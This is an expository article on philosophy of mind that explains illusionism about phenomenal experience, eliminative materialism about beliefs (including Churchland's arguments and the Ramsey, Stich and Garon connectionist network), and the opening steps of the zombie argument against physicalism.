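# Eliminative Materialism and the Claim That Phenomenal Experience Is an Illusion

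## What phenomenal experience is supposed to be, and what it means to deny it

Eliminative materialism is the view that some kinds of mental states that people ordinarily believe in do not exist and will have no place in a mature science. Some eliminative materialists say this of beliefs and desires. Illusionists say something similar about felt experience. Pains, tastes and colour sensations seem to have qualities that make it "like something" to have them, but illusionists hold that no experience has any such quality and that people misread their own brain states. Most philosophers disagree, as Shabasson (2024) acknowledges in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, which argues against the majority.

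The philosopher Keith Frankish proposed the name "illusionism" in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) because "eliminativism" suggests a mere error of theory, whereas an illusion can be powerful and can persist after people discover that it is one. The position is older than the name. Its best-known defender, Daniel Dennett, argued for it from the 1980s. In the 1950s, Ullin Place and J. J. C. Smart, who identified sensations with brain processes, also denied that sensations have special felt properties, which Place called "mythological". The Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu held a related view long before modern science.

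### What the brain does, and what it is like

When a person looks at a red spot on a white wall, light from the spot reaches the retina, receptors respond, and the visual system distinguishes the resulting signal from the one a green spot would have caused. The person can point to the spot, say that it is red, and remember it the next day. All of this concerns what the person's internal states do. Properties of this sort are called functional, and they are defined by a state's causes, its effects and its relations to other states. They can occur at any scale. Frankish (2024) points out in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* that the fine detail of neurons can matter a great deal to a functional account, as long as it matters through what the neurons do.

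Many people would add that the spot also looks a certain way to the person, and that this look, its redness, does not seem to be one more item on the list of things the brain does. Thomas Nagel supplied the standard phrase for this in 1974, when he wrote that a creature is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that creature, from its own point of view. Consciousness in this sense is called phenomenal consciousness, and a mental state has it when there is something it is like to be in that state. Philosophers call the felt qualities phenomenal properties, or qualia (singular: quale). Phenomenal realism is the view that experiences really have these properties. People supposedly find out about their own qualia by introspection, which here means whatever processes lead a person to form representations of, or judgements about, their current mental states.

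In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) distinguishes the easy problems of consciousness from the hard problem. The easy problems are to explain how the brain performs functions such as telling red from green, directing attention, and producing a verbal report. Chalmers allows that solving them may take a century or two, but he calls them easy because we know what kind of answer to look for, namely a mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is to explain why any of this processing is accompanied by experience. Chalmers illustrates the difference with the gene. If a biologist explained how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, someone who objected that this doesn't explain how DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene", since being a gene consists in doing that job. But someone who hears a full account of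 how the brain discriminates and reports colours, and then asks why red looks like anything, does not seem to have misunderstood a word.

The idea of an "explanatory gap" comes from Levine (1983). *Materialism and Qualia* compares the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre that philosophers used as a stand-in for whatever the right brain state turns out to be). Before physicists knew what heat was, people knew it by its effects, such as expanding the mercury in thermometers and causing sensations of warmth. Once chemistry and physics show how moving molecules produce these effects, nothing about heat remains to be explained except the sensation of warmth itself, which poses the same problem as pain. C-fibre firing can explain pain's causal role equally well, such as how a sharp object piercing the skin leads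 to avoidance, but it does not explain why pain feels the way it does. Levine makes the same point about colour. If R is the complete physical story of seeing red and G is that of seeing green, it seems just as easy to imagine that G underlies the experience we have when we look at a ripe red apple as to imagine that R does.

Physicalism, or materialism, is the view that everything is physical or is fixed by the physical facts. Levine was explicit that the explanatory gap does not refute physicalism, because a gap in what people can explain need not be a gap in the world. But he thought the gap left physicalists with a problem, because even if pain is a physical state, it is hard to see what evidence would show which one. For example, if aliens with hydraulic nervous systems behaved exactly as people in pain do, we could say that pain is C-fibre firing and the aliens lack it, or that pain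 is either C-fibre firing or the opening of the aliens' valves. Chalmers goes further and concludes that experience is something over and above the physical, relying on the claim that any physical process could conceivably occur without it. Zombies, imagined physical duplicates of people with no phenomenal consciousness, illustrate that claim.

### The features of qualia

So far we have described the felt redness only as "what it is like". *Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988) lists the features that philosophers had traditionally ascribed to qualia, to argue that nothing has them. Frankish uses much the same list. For the red spot, the features are as follows.

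- **Simple.** The redness has no parts. A person cannot break it down into components as one can a chord or a recipe.
- **Ineffable.** However eloquent the person is, no description will convey the exact look of the spot to someone who has never had a similar experience.
- **Intrinsic.** The redness is what it is in itself, whatever it causes and whatever it resembles. The person's tendency to say "red", or to think of blood, is no part of it.
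- **Private.** Nobody else can inspect it. Two people may agree on every colour word and pass every test of colour vision, and still, it seems, neither could check that red looks the same to the other.
- **Immediately known.** The person does not infer the redness from anything or detect it with an instrument. It is simply present to them. Many realists call this relation acquaintance, meaning awareness that does not pass through a representation that could be wrong.

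The features support one another. A simple quality has no parts to describe, which is part of why it would be ineffable. If the quality is intrinsic, tests that measure only causes and effects would miss it, which is why it would be private.

Many realists reject all of this. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, instead defines phenomenal consciousness by examples. The positive examples include seeing a page, imagining the Eiffel Tower, feeling sudden fear on the road and dreaming. The negative ones include the growth of fingernails and knowing that six times four is twenty-four while not thinking about it. Phenomenal consciousness is then the most obvious thing that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack. Schwitzgebel guesses that none of the disputed features is true of experience in general, and that phenomenal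 consciousness exists regardless.

The definition is attractive, but an illusionist may be able to accept it. In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to critics, Frankish (2016) says that what needs explaining is whatever we call "conscious experience", and leaves open whether it involves real phenomenal properties or only the illusion of them. Pointing at examples identifies the states without settling their underlying nature. Frankish has since shifted the focus of the dispute from the list of odd features to a single one. Frankish (2024) identifies the core of realism as the claim that phenomenal properties are irreducibly subjective, meaning that they exist only for the subject and that no account of what a state does could capture them. Other philosophers doubt that the vocabulary is clear enough for anyone to affirm or deny much with it. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016)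 complains that "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" are technical terms that philosophers define by one another, and is sceptical of illusionism too.

### Three responses to an anomaly

Frankish introduces the available positions by comparing them to responses to apparent psychokinesis. Suppose someone appears to move objects by thought alone. Scientists could accept that psychokinesis is real and revise physics to include psychic forces. They could accept that it is real but argue that it depends on something already known, such as electromagnetism. Or they could conclude that nobody moves anything by thought, and try to find out how the trick works.

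Most views of phenomenal consciousness fall into three groups. Radical realists accept that experiences have phenomenal properties and hold that explaining them will take a major addition to our picture of nature. This group includes dualists such as Chalmers, who proposes to treat experience as a basic feature of the world, like mass and charge, with its own laws connecting it to physical processes. Conservative realists also accept phenomenal properties, but expect the existing sciences to explain them. Most conventional physicalists belong to this group, including those who hold that the redness of an experience consists in how the brain represents the object seen. Illusionists deny that phenomenal properties exist. They agree with radical realists that such properties would not fit into physical science, and with conservative realists that science does not need an overhaul.

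These positions do not line up exactly with physicalism and its rejection. A physicalist could be a radical, holding that experience is physical but that present physics lacks the means to explain it. Illusionism does not require physicalism either, and James Tartaglia combines it with the view that reality is not fundamentally physical. But nearly all illusionists are physicalists who think that conventional physicalists claim to explain more than they can.

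If phenomenal properties don't exist, there is no hard problem of explaining how brain processes produce them. Illusionists must instead explain why experiences seem to have these properties and why the impression is so hard to shake. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) recasts it as a question for everyone, the meta-problem of why people think consciousness is hard to explain. Chalmers is not an illusionist, but he says in the same article that materialists should be.

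The psychokinesis comparison somewhat favours the illusionist. Reports of psychokinesis come from a few performers, and a sceptic can film them from another angle. Everyone reports experience, and each witness is also the person supposedly being fooled. Frankish would say that this is why the illusion is so convincing. A realist will say that the comparison assumes experience is something we could be fooled about.

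### Strong and weak illusionism

Conservative realists often grant that felt redness is not really ineffable, private or intrinsic, and say that introspection misleads people on these points. But they insist that the redness is real. Frankish calls this view weak illusionism, and notes that "weak realism" would be an equally good name. Strong illusionists deny that experiences have phenomenal properties at all, physical or otherwise. From here on, "illusionism" without qualification means the strong view.

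To keep the two apart, Frankish uses the term "quasi-phenomenal property" for a physical, non-phenomenal property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. In the red spot example, quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever in the person's brain state triggers the judgement that the experience has a reddish feel. It may be a messy set of neural features with no natural unity. It is neither reddish nor felt, and explaining it is a task for ordinary neuroscience. Strong illusionists hold that introspection only ever responds to properties of this kind.

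This creates a difficulty for weak illusionists. They need phenomenal redness to be more than whatever causes people to judge that there is phenomenal redness. Otherwise they are calling it real only in the sense that a conjuror's psychic powers are real. But they also need it to be something physical science can explain. Frankish asks what is left of the felt quality without privacy, ineffability and the rest, and doubts that there is an answer. If there is none, the intermediate positions fail, leaving only radical realism and illusionism. Conservative realists reply that the quality is a physical property, and that there only appears to be a gap because people have two very different concepts of it, a scientific one and one they apply from the inside. Whether that reply works is one of the main questions in the literature on zombies.

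### What illusionists do not deny

Illusionists accept that people perceive, hurt, report what is happening to them and care about it. Their claim that experience is an illusion can easily sound like a denial that anyone sees anything or feels pain. The philosopher Galen Strawson takes it that way, and concludes that if illusionists were right there would be no suffering. But Dennett grants in *Quining Qualia* that conscious experience is real and has properties, and denies only that any of those properties are special in the ways qualia are meant to be. Frankish gives the example of someone looking at a red postbox. The person may be right that the box is red, where red is a way of reflecting light, but wrong that the experience of it has a reddish feel.

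Pain is the harder case. Frankish describes pain in the functional sense as a complex reaction to harm, with bodily, emotional and behavioural parts. In the phenomenal sense, pain is a simple awfulness, distinct from every reaction. Illusionists accept that pain exists in the functional sense but deny that the simple awfulness does. Strawson thinks this changes the meaning of the word "pain". Frankish answers that illusionists are not denying that people feel pain, just as biologists who gave up the idea of a vital force were not denying that people are alive.

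*Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind*, an interview published by Frankish and Sklutová (2022), defines being under the illusion of perceiving something as undergoing the psychological effects that perceiving it would have, such as beliefs, emotions and memories, all understood functionally. This definition avoids another misleading suggestion of the word "illusion", that there is a picture in the mind with felt colours of its own. An illusion of that kind would need the properties it was meant to explain away. Learning that there is an illusion does not make it go away, just as measuring the lines in a visual illusion does not make them look equal.

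Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, argues that the dispute is at bottom only about words. Illusionists use "phenomenal consciousness" in senses where its existence can reasonably be doubted, while their opponents use it in senses where it can't, and Niikawa finds no single sense in which the two sides disagree about whether such doubt is reasonable. This probably explains some of the exasperation on both sides. It is less convincing as an account of Chalmers and Frankish, who largely agree that the issue is whether anything remains to be explained once science has explained everything the brain does.

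### Experience or reports of it

Part of that disagreement concerns what counts as evidence. In *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2004) holds that there are two classes of data. When someone listens to music, a scientist can record third-person data such as the sound, the activity of the auditory cortex and what the listener says. How the music sounds to the listener is a first-person datum, and Chalmers holds that a science that left it out would be incomplete. He then argues that third-person data concern only the structure and dynamics of physical systems, that structure and dynamics explain only more structure and dynamics, and that explaining these does not explain how the music sounds. An illusionist will not accept the last step, because it assumes from the start that the sound's felt quality is a further fact.

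In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) defends a different rule, which he calls heterophenomenology (the phenomenology of another person). Researchers should record what subjects say, work out what they believe about their experience, and stay neutral on whether those beliefs are true. Dennett thinks good psychologists already do this. When Roger Shepard showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object, most said they solved the problem by rotating an image in the mind. Shepard tested this by timing them, and found that answers took longer in proportion to the angle between the objects, at about 60 degrees a second. The timings did not settle what the subjects were doing, and rival explanations followed.

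Levine objected that the primary data are experiences, not people's judgments about them. Dennett replies with a dilemma. If you have experiences that you don't believe you have, they are as hidden from you as from the experimenter, so they are useless as data. If you believe you have experiences that you don't have, then the belief is what needs explaining. This reply is hard to fault as a rule for running experiments, but it is less effective against Chalmers, whose claim is about what a finished theory must explain. A person with a toothache, Chalmers would say, has an ache as well as a belief about one, and the second half of Dennett's dilemma matters only if that belief could be false while the person attends to the tooth.

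In a passage that Dennett quotes, Chalmers concedes that both approaches can accommodate the same experiments and differ over how to interpret them. Suppose neuroscientists had a complete record of the neural activity of the person looking at the red spot, and could use it to explain why the person says and believes that the spot looks red. Dennett would think nothing was left to explain, but Chalmers would still want to know why the spot looks like anything to the person.

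## Eliminative materialism: the argument that common-sense psychology is a failed theory

Dennett and Chalmers disagree about what a science of the mind has to explain, but both begin with how people describe their minds in everyday words such as "pain", "looks red" and "believes". Eliminative materialists argue that these words get their meaning from a theory, that the theory is badly wrong, and that some of its terms may therefore refer to nothing.

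Eliminative materialists usually model their argument on the rejection of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed was released in burning. Lavoisier explained burning better as combination with oxygen, and chemists concluded that phlogiston had never existed. Similarly, belief in demons declined as doctors found other explanations for seizures and madness.

But the things a false theory describes may still exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move and what they are, but Copernicus's theory still included planets. Physicists rejected early theories of light but kept the word, identifying light with electromagnetic radiation. This is called reduction, and it happens when the new theory contains something that the old term can be understood as having named all along. Elimination happens when the new theory contains no such thing.

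Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, admit that philosophers of science have no general rule for deciding between the two. They suggest looking in the new theory for anything similar enough to the old entity. Physicists dropped caloric, the elastic fluid they had once identified with heat, because it was too unlike the motion of molecules. Ramsey and colleagues call this a judgment call, and people judge differently. The philosopher William Lycan would still say that people have beliefs even if beliefs turned out to have only a few of the properties common sense gives them. Ramsey and colleagues reply that by this standard phlogiston also exists and is oxygen.

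According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Stich later concluded that there may be no principled way to tell when a term fails to refer, in which case the question of whether beliefs exist has no clear answer. This is equally awkward for people who say beliefs exist and people who deny it. Weak and strong illusionists face a similar difficulty over qualia, since they disagree about how many supposed features felt redness can lose and still count as real.

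### Sensations and demons

Philosophers first tried this kind of argument on sensations. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), gave the name "phenomenological fallacy" to the mistake of treating a description of how things look as a description of objects on a sort of internal cinema screen. This mistake makes sensations seem impossible to fit into physics. Suppose someone stares at a bright red patch, turns to a white wall and reports a green after-image. Nothing on the wall or in the brain is green, so if the report describes a green object, physics has no place for that object. Place thought the report means that the person is having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light. Having that experience requires a suitable process in the brain, but nothing green.

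Place identified consciousness with a brain process, as physicists identify lightning with a motion of electric charges, so he was not an eliminativist about consciousness. We accept the identity for lightning because the charges explain why observers report a flash, and Place expected brain processes to explain introspective reports in the same way. A realist can agree that there is no green object when someone has a green after-image and still ask what makes that experience similar to seeing green, if not a felt greenness that both share.

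Paul Feyerabend drew a more radical conclusion in two 1963 articles. He held that common-sense mental notions are essentially non-physical, so if any form of physicalism is true, there are no mental processes as common sense understands them. Historians often trace eliminative materialism to these articles, though a 2021 chapter is titled *Feyerabend Never Was an Eliminative Materialist*. According to Closer To Truth's *Feyerabend’s Revisable Disposable Mind*, his main claim was methodological, that nobody can rule out materialism by appealing to common sense or to acquaintance with their own mind.

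Rorty (1965), in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, developed the comparison with demons through the example of a tribe who believe that each illness has its own demon. After eating sacred mushrooms, their witch doctors see a blue demon with a long nose beside people with epilepsy and a fat red one beside people with pneumonia. They give pneumonia patients a mould that they believe the red demon dislikes. None of their predictions need fail. A clever witch doctor could accept all of modern medicine and add that germs cause disease only when a demon is present. We would still say that there are no demons, because believing in them raises pointless questions, such as why only witch doctors see them and why germs can't cause disease alone.

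Rorty suggests that the same could happen to sensations. If neuroscience explained everything that sensations now explain, a scientist could tell someone who reports a pain that they have been reporting the firing of their C-fibres all along, and that it would be simpler to say so. Rorty claims only that we could then drop the word "pain" without losing any ability to describe and predict, not that anyone will, since dropping it would be enormously inconvenient. Rorty says we could also, in principle, replace talk of tables with talk of clouds of molecules, and thinks we say that tables exist but demons don't only because the word "table" is too useful to drop.

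That is hard to accept, because how useful a word is seems a poor guide to whether the thing exists. Rorty also sees a difference between demons and sensations. We can tell the witch doctors that the demons they saw were hallucinations, which places the demons in the mind, but pains are already in the mind, so we can't explain them away like this. Rorty therefore has to say that people who report pains are responding directly to brain processes and have learned the wrong words for them. His argument assumes that nobody is aware of anything, in the relevant sense, before learning a language, which he thinks Wittgenstein and his followers have established. Anyone who thinks a newborn baby can feel a pinprick will reject that assumption.

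Critics also complained that Rorty seemed to say both that sensations do not exist and that they are brain processes. In 1972 William Lycan and George Pappas argued that a materialist has to choose between these claims. If "pain" names a brain process, pains exist and the view is ordinary reductive materialism. If it names nothing, the view is eliminative. Rorty later recommended abandoning both versions.

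### Churchland's case against beliefs and desires

By 1981, the target of eliminative materialism had changed to propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is the case. These states are the core of common-sense psychology, which philosophers call folk psychology. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argues in four steps that they may not exist.

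The opening premise is that common-sense psychology is an empirical theory. People explain and predict one another's behaviour, and Churchland thinks that doing so takes laws, at least rough ones. These laws have the same form as the laws of physics, except that they refer to propositions where physics refers to numbers:

- For any body x, if x has mass m and a net force f acts on it, then x accelerates at f/m.
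- For any person x and proposition p, if x fears that p, then x desires that not-p.
- For any person x and propositions p and q, if x believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, x believes that q.

If common-sense psychology is a theory, introspection can't independently confirm it, because people use its concepts to describe what they find. Churchland compares our certainty that we have beliefs with the certainty of ancient observers who saw the sphere of the heavens turning.

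Churchland next argues that common-sense psychology explains too little. It offers almost no account of sleep, mental illness, differences in intelligence, memory retrieval, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It does worst on learning, which it treats as storing and manipulating propositions, but infants have to learn how to do that in the first place, and animals learn a great deal without language.

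The third premise is that the theory has stagnated. People once applied it to the wind, the moon and the sea, but now apply it only to humans and the higher animals. Churchland thinks that even there we explain behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did.

Finally, common-sense psychology fits badly with the other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly form a single account of what human beings are, and beliefs and desires have no place in it so far. Churchland concludes only that common-sense psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

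These premises are not equally strong. Common-sense psychology could fail to explain sleep and still be right about beliefs, and the philosophers Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied that an incomplete theory need not be radically false. Defenders of common-sense psychology also dispute that it has stagnated, citing research in scientific psychology that grew out of common-sense ideas. The poor fit with neuroscience is more worrying, because it suggests that the word "belief" may not refer to anything in the brain.

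Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, reply that a belief is an abstract functional state that many different physical systems could have, so neuroscientists shouldn't expect to find it by examining neurons. Churchland responds with a parody. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits such as "mercury" and "sulphur". An alchemist faced with chemistry could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" was really a functional state, defined by dispositions to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with other substances. That defence would have protected a terrible theory, so a functional definition isn't enough by itself to vindicate a theory. The parody doesn't show that beliefs are as useless as the alchemists' spirits, and a functionalist who can point to structures that play the role of beliefs has a much better defence than the alchemist.

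### A memory with no separate beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues tried to describe a memory with no such structures. They begin with common-sense assumptions about beliefs and desires. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant. She believes she can do either at her office, so she goes there. On the common-sense view, it is possible that only one of these desires moved her on this occasion, even if the other would have been enough. People can also lose beliefs one at a time on this view, so Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for the assumptions that beliefs and desires are separate states, that each has a content, and that each can cause something while the others do nothing.

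They then built a small neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. It had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They encoded 16 sentences as strings of ones and zeros, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. Ten of the sentences were true and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". A learning algorithm adjusted the connection strengths, called weights, and a number called a bias on each hidden and output unit, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised to sentences outside the training set, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

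So the network stores the information that dogs have fur across many weights. Each of these weights also helps to encode other sentences, and the network uses many weights to produce each answer. In older computer models of memory, which give every proposition its own node, a researcher can delete one fact without changing the rest, or check whether a fact played a part in an answer. Ramsey and colleagues argue that for their network it makes no sense to ask whether the stored sentence about dogs' fur helped to produce the answer about cats' legs.

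They also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no part of the difference could be identified as the added belief. The networks also shared no feature, describable in terms of weights and units, that made both count as storing the fact that dogs have fur. If human memory works like this, there is no fact about which of Alice's desires made her go to the office, and nothing in her brain is the sort of thing common sense calls a belief or a desire.

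Critics looked for beliefs elsewhere in the network. One proposal was that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity across the four hidden units when the network receives that sentence. But this pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without often thinking about it. Another proposal was that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is inactive, as was possible with Alice's desires.

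Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be seriously undermined if someone found a hidden way in which the network stores sentences separately. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel argued that more sophisticated analysis can pick out causally relevant pieces of stored information in such networks. Other critics, including Dennett, thought that common-sense psychology does not assume separate inner structures at all. Ramsey and colleagues concluded only that if memory is like their network, there are no beliefs. They took no position on whether memory is like that, and a network with four hidden units is not evidence about the human brain. But they did give a concrete answer to people who said they could not imagine a psychology without beliefs.

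### Three objections

Many philosophers think that eliminative materialism refutes itself. To assert something sincerely, you must believe it, so anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. Paul Churchland answers with an analogy from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, when people thought that a vital spirit made things alive, someone could have argued that anyone who denies vital spirit must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to assert anything. That argument fails because it assumes the vitalist account of life, just as the objection to eliminative materialism assumes the common-sense account of assertion.

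This answers the quick version of the objection, but eliminative materialists have yet to explain assertion without belief, the way biologists eventually explained life without vital spirit. Paul Boghossian argued further that the reasons for denying that beliefs have content apply equally to sentences, in which case the eliminativist can't even call common-sense psychology false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that an eliminativist would need a new theory of meaning that doesn't rely on truth conditions. They thought this made the view implausible but not incoherent.

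The second objection is that common-sense psychology predicts too well to be radically false. If a friend says she wants to see you and will be at the station at three, you can usually find her there, and no neuroscientist could predict that as well from a brain scan. Churchland agrees that our success is "remarkable", but replies that false theories often look successful until a better one comes along, because people overlook their failures. He also imagines a future neuroscience that explains the success. It holds that our real cognitive states are complicated structures in a space of four or five dimensions, and that the sentences we assent to are their one-dimensional shadows. But shadows carry information about what casts them. If beliefs correspond even that closely to something real, it might be more natural to say that common sense was partly right about them than that they don't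 exist. Some philosophers call this middle position revisionary materialism, and Patricia Churchland and John Bickle have both pointed out that the history of science is full of such cases.

Others deny the premise that common-sense psychology is a theory. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, hold that the argument for eliminative materialism is valid but that this premise is false. Simulation theorists think we predict other people by feeding pretend beliefs and desires into our own decision-making and seeing what we would decide, which requires no psychological laws.

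The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a good case that eliminativism could be true even if common-sense psychology isn't a theory. The eliminativist only has to claim that our concept of belief sets requirements that nothing comes close to meeting. Cherubs, for example, don't exist, even though they aren't part of any scientific theory. But if it isn't a theory, Churchland loses most of his evidence, because it hardly matters that common-sense psychology has failed to explain sleep or to improve since Sophocles. The eliminativist would then have to show directly that nothing in the brain meets the requirements for being a belief.

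### Beliefs are one target and qualia another

Not all eliminative materialists deny conscious experience, though people often assume they do. The Churchlands mainly attack beliefs and desires. In 1981, Paul Churchland described qualia and "raw feels" as obstacles to materialism that were already dissolving, and both Churchlands have mostly expected neuroscience to reduce sensations to brain states, as physics reduced light to electromagnetic waves. On that view, pains are real, and neuroscientists will discover what they are.

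Dennett, Rey and Frankish target phenomenal experience rather than beliefs. Dennett rejects qualia but regards beliefs as real, if abstract, patterns that we rely on when we treat someone as a rational agent. Rey argues that it seems easy to imagine a computer that has every feature scientific theories identify with consciousness, such as monitoring its own states, but lacks what people think of as real consciousness. He suggests that the "inner light" this computer lacks may not exist in anyone, whereas most people would infer that the theories leave something out.

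It is difficult to eliminate both beliefs and qualia. Illusionists explain why people seem to have qualia by appealing to the beliefs and other representations that people form about their experiences. Someone who also eliminated beliefs would have to describe the illusion in other terms, presumably those of a future neuroscience.

Frankish's preference for the name "illusionism" reflects a difference between phenomenal properties and things like phlogiston. A chemist who gives up phlogiston can look at a candle without seeming to see phlogiston escape, but a person who becomes convinced that pains have no felt quality will find that a toothache seems just as awful as before. Illusionists are still eliminativists about phenomenal properties, but unlike the defenders of oxygen, they have to solve the illusion problem, which is to explain why the properties they reject seem to exist.

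### Is "consciousness" a useful category?

Some philosophers want science to drop certain concepts even though they accept that those concepts refer to real things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weeds. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category because it depends on what gardeners want and groups unrelated plants together. Paul Griffiths has argued that "emotion" is such a category, since it covers both automatic reactions such as fear and states such as jealousy that depend much more on thought and culture.

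Bayne's *Scientific American* essay *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (2026) raises the same possibility for consciousness. Researchers in different disciplines use the word for sentience, awareness, experience or qualia, and it isn't clear that they are all talking about the same thing. A good scientific concept groups things that share an underlying nature. Bayne thinks "consciousness" may turn out to do this, or it may combine things that don't belong together or separate things that do.

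Part of the evidence comes from other languages. Bayne cites the Oxford philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who argued in a 1988 paper, "Yishi, Duh, Um, and Consciousness", that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century have no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness". Bayne adds the example of Mapudungun, an Indigenous language of Chile. Its word *rakizuam* partly overlaps in meaning with "consciousness", but also includes awareness of depending on other people and the natural world.

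Bayne grants that this doesn't settle the question by itself, because none of these languages had a word for quarks either. But the comparison is a little too favorable to the realist. Nobody would expect people to notice quarks without instruments, whereas phenomenal consciousness is supposed to be the most obvious thing there is, so it is surprising that so many people had no name for it. A realist can reply that someone may know what pain and the taste of honey are like, and have words for both, without needing a general term for what they have in common.

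## The zombie argument against physicalism, step by step

Eliminative materialists argue from the track record of theories. The best-known argument that experience is something over and above the physical instead starts from an imaginary creature, the zombie. It requires no experiment, because it depends only on whether such a creature could exist.

### What a zombie is

Seager's *Are Zombies Logically Possible?* defines a zombie as a being that is physically indistinguishable from a human and lives in a world with our physical laws, but has no consciousness. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers describes his own zombie twin. Chalmers is looking at the trees outside his window, eating a chocolate bar and feeling a dull ache in his right shoulder. The twin is identical to him molecule for molecule and has identical surroundings, so the twin's brain processes the light from the trees in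 the same way, and if Chalmers rubs his shoulder, so does the twin. The twin is awake, can pay attention to things and report his internal states, and will even say that he is conscious, but there is nothing it is like to be him.

In the zombie's world, every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a condition philosophers call the causal closure of the physical. Without it, a physicalist could ignore zombies. Physicalists think physical processes fully explain how our bodies move, so a creature whose movements had no physical explanation would not be a duplicate of what they think we are.

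Zombies also differ from behavioural and functional duplicates. A behavioural duplicate acts like a person but could be a robot with different insides. A functional duplicate has the same internal organisation as a person but could have silicon chips in place of neurons. Many physicalists accept that such creatures might lack experience. Someone who thinks that pain is the firing of C-fibres, for example, would expect a silicon duplicate to feel no pain. Only a complete physical duplicate without consciousness is a problem for every kind of physicalist.

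Chalmers doesn't think zombies exist, and he expects that any replica of him in the real world would be conscious. The question is whether zombies are possible in a broader sense, which includes worlds where the laws linking brains to experience are different or missing.

### From Stout to Chalmers

Descartes believed that no machine could use language creatively or respond sensibly to every situation, so he would not have expected a mindless body to pass for a person. In the nineteenth century, scientists began to think that physical causes explain all physical events, including human behaviour. Some thinkers who accepted this still believed that experience was not physical, and concluded that it has no effects, a view called epiphenomenalism. T. H. Huxley called human beings "conscious automata".

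Robert Kirk's *Zombies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes an early description of a zombie world by G. F. Stout. In 1931 Stout pointed out that if experiences have no effects, the world could have gone on just the same without them. Human bodies would still have built bridges, used telephones, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism. Stout found this incredible and used it as an objection to epiphenomenalism.

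In 1970 Keith Campbell imagined an "imitation man" whose brain states matched ours physically and chemically, but who felt no pain and saw no colours. Kirk introduced the word "zombie" in 1974 and used the idea against physicalism. He later changed sides, and a comment on The Brains Blog's *Kirk Takes Zombies Back* mentions a 1979 paper in which he already argued for materialism. Philosophers who used the idea in the 1970s typically assumed that zombies were possible. Chalmers gave the most systematic arguments that they are, and most of the later debate is about his version.

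### Why physicalists need zombies to be impossible

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke (1980) imagines God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. If the air molecules move fast enough, the earth is hot even if nobody is there to feel it. Creating someone who feels the heat is a separate task. To make C-fibres fire, God only has to create beings with C-fibres and stimulate them. But it seems that God would then have to do something more to make those beings feel the firing as pain, rather than as a tickle, as warmth, or not at all. If so, pain is not the firing of C-fibres, because if they were the same thing, creating one would create the other.

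The same picture applies to the whole universe. Chalmers (2018) writes in *Zombies and the Explanatory Gap* that if materialism is true, God only had to create things like atoms and fields and arrange them correctly. Cells, organisms, tables and consciousness all followed automatically. If God could have done all of this and ended up with a zombie world, consciousness took extra work, and materialism is false. God is a metaphor here. Philosophers usually make the same point with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been.

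Physicalists have to say that zombies are metaphysically impossible, meaning that no possible world, whatever its laws, duplicates ours physically but lacks consciousness. The weaker claim that the laws of nature rule out zombies isn't enough, because a dualist like Chalmers can agree with it. He believes in additional laws of nature that connect brain processes with experience.

### The simple argument, and what "conceivable" means

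The simplest version of the argument has three lines:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If something is conceivable, then it is possible.
3. So it is possible for zombies to exist.

If zombies are possible, physicalism is false. The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether the premises are true depends on what "conceivable" means.

Christopher Hill, a physicalist, once argued that there is no conceptual tie between pain and C-fibres because someone could fully master either concept without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, by this standard, it is also conceivable that pi is a rational number, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Someone can understand circles and ratios perfectly well without knowing the proof that pi is irrational. But pi could not have been rational, so being conceivable in this loose sense doesn't make something possible. A looser standard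 for conceivability therefore makes the conceivability of zombies weaker evidence that they are possible.

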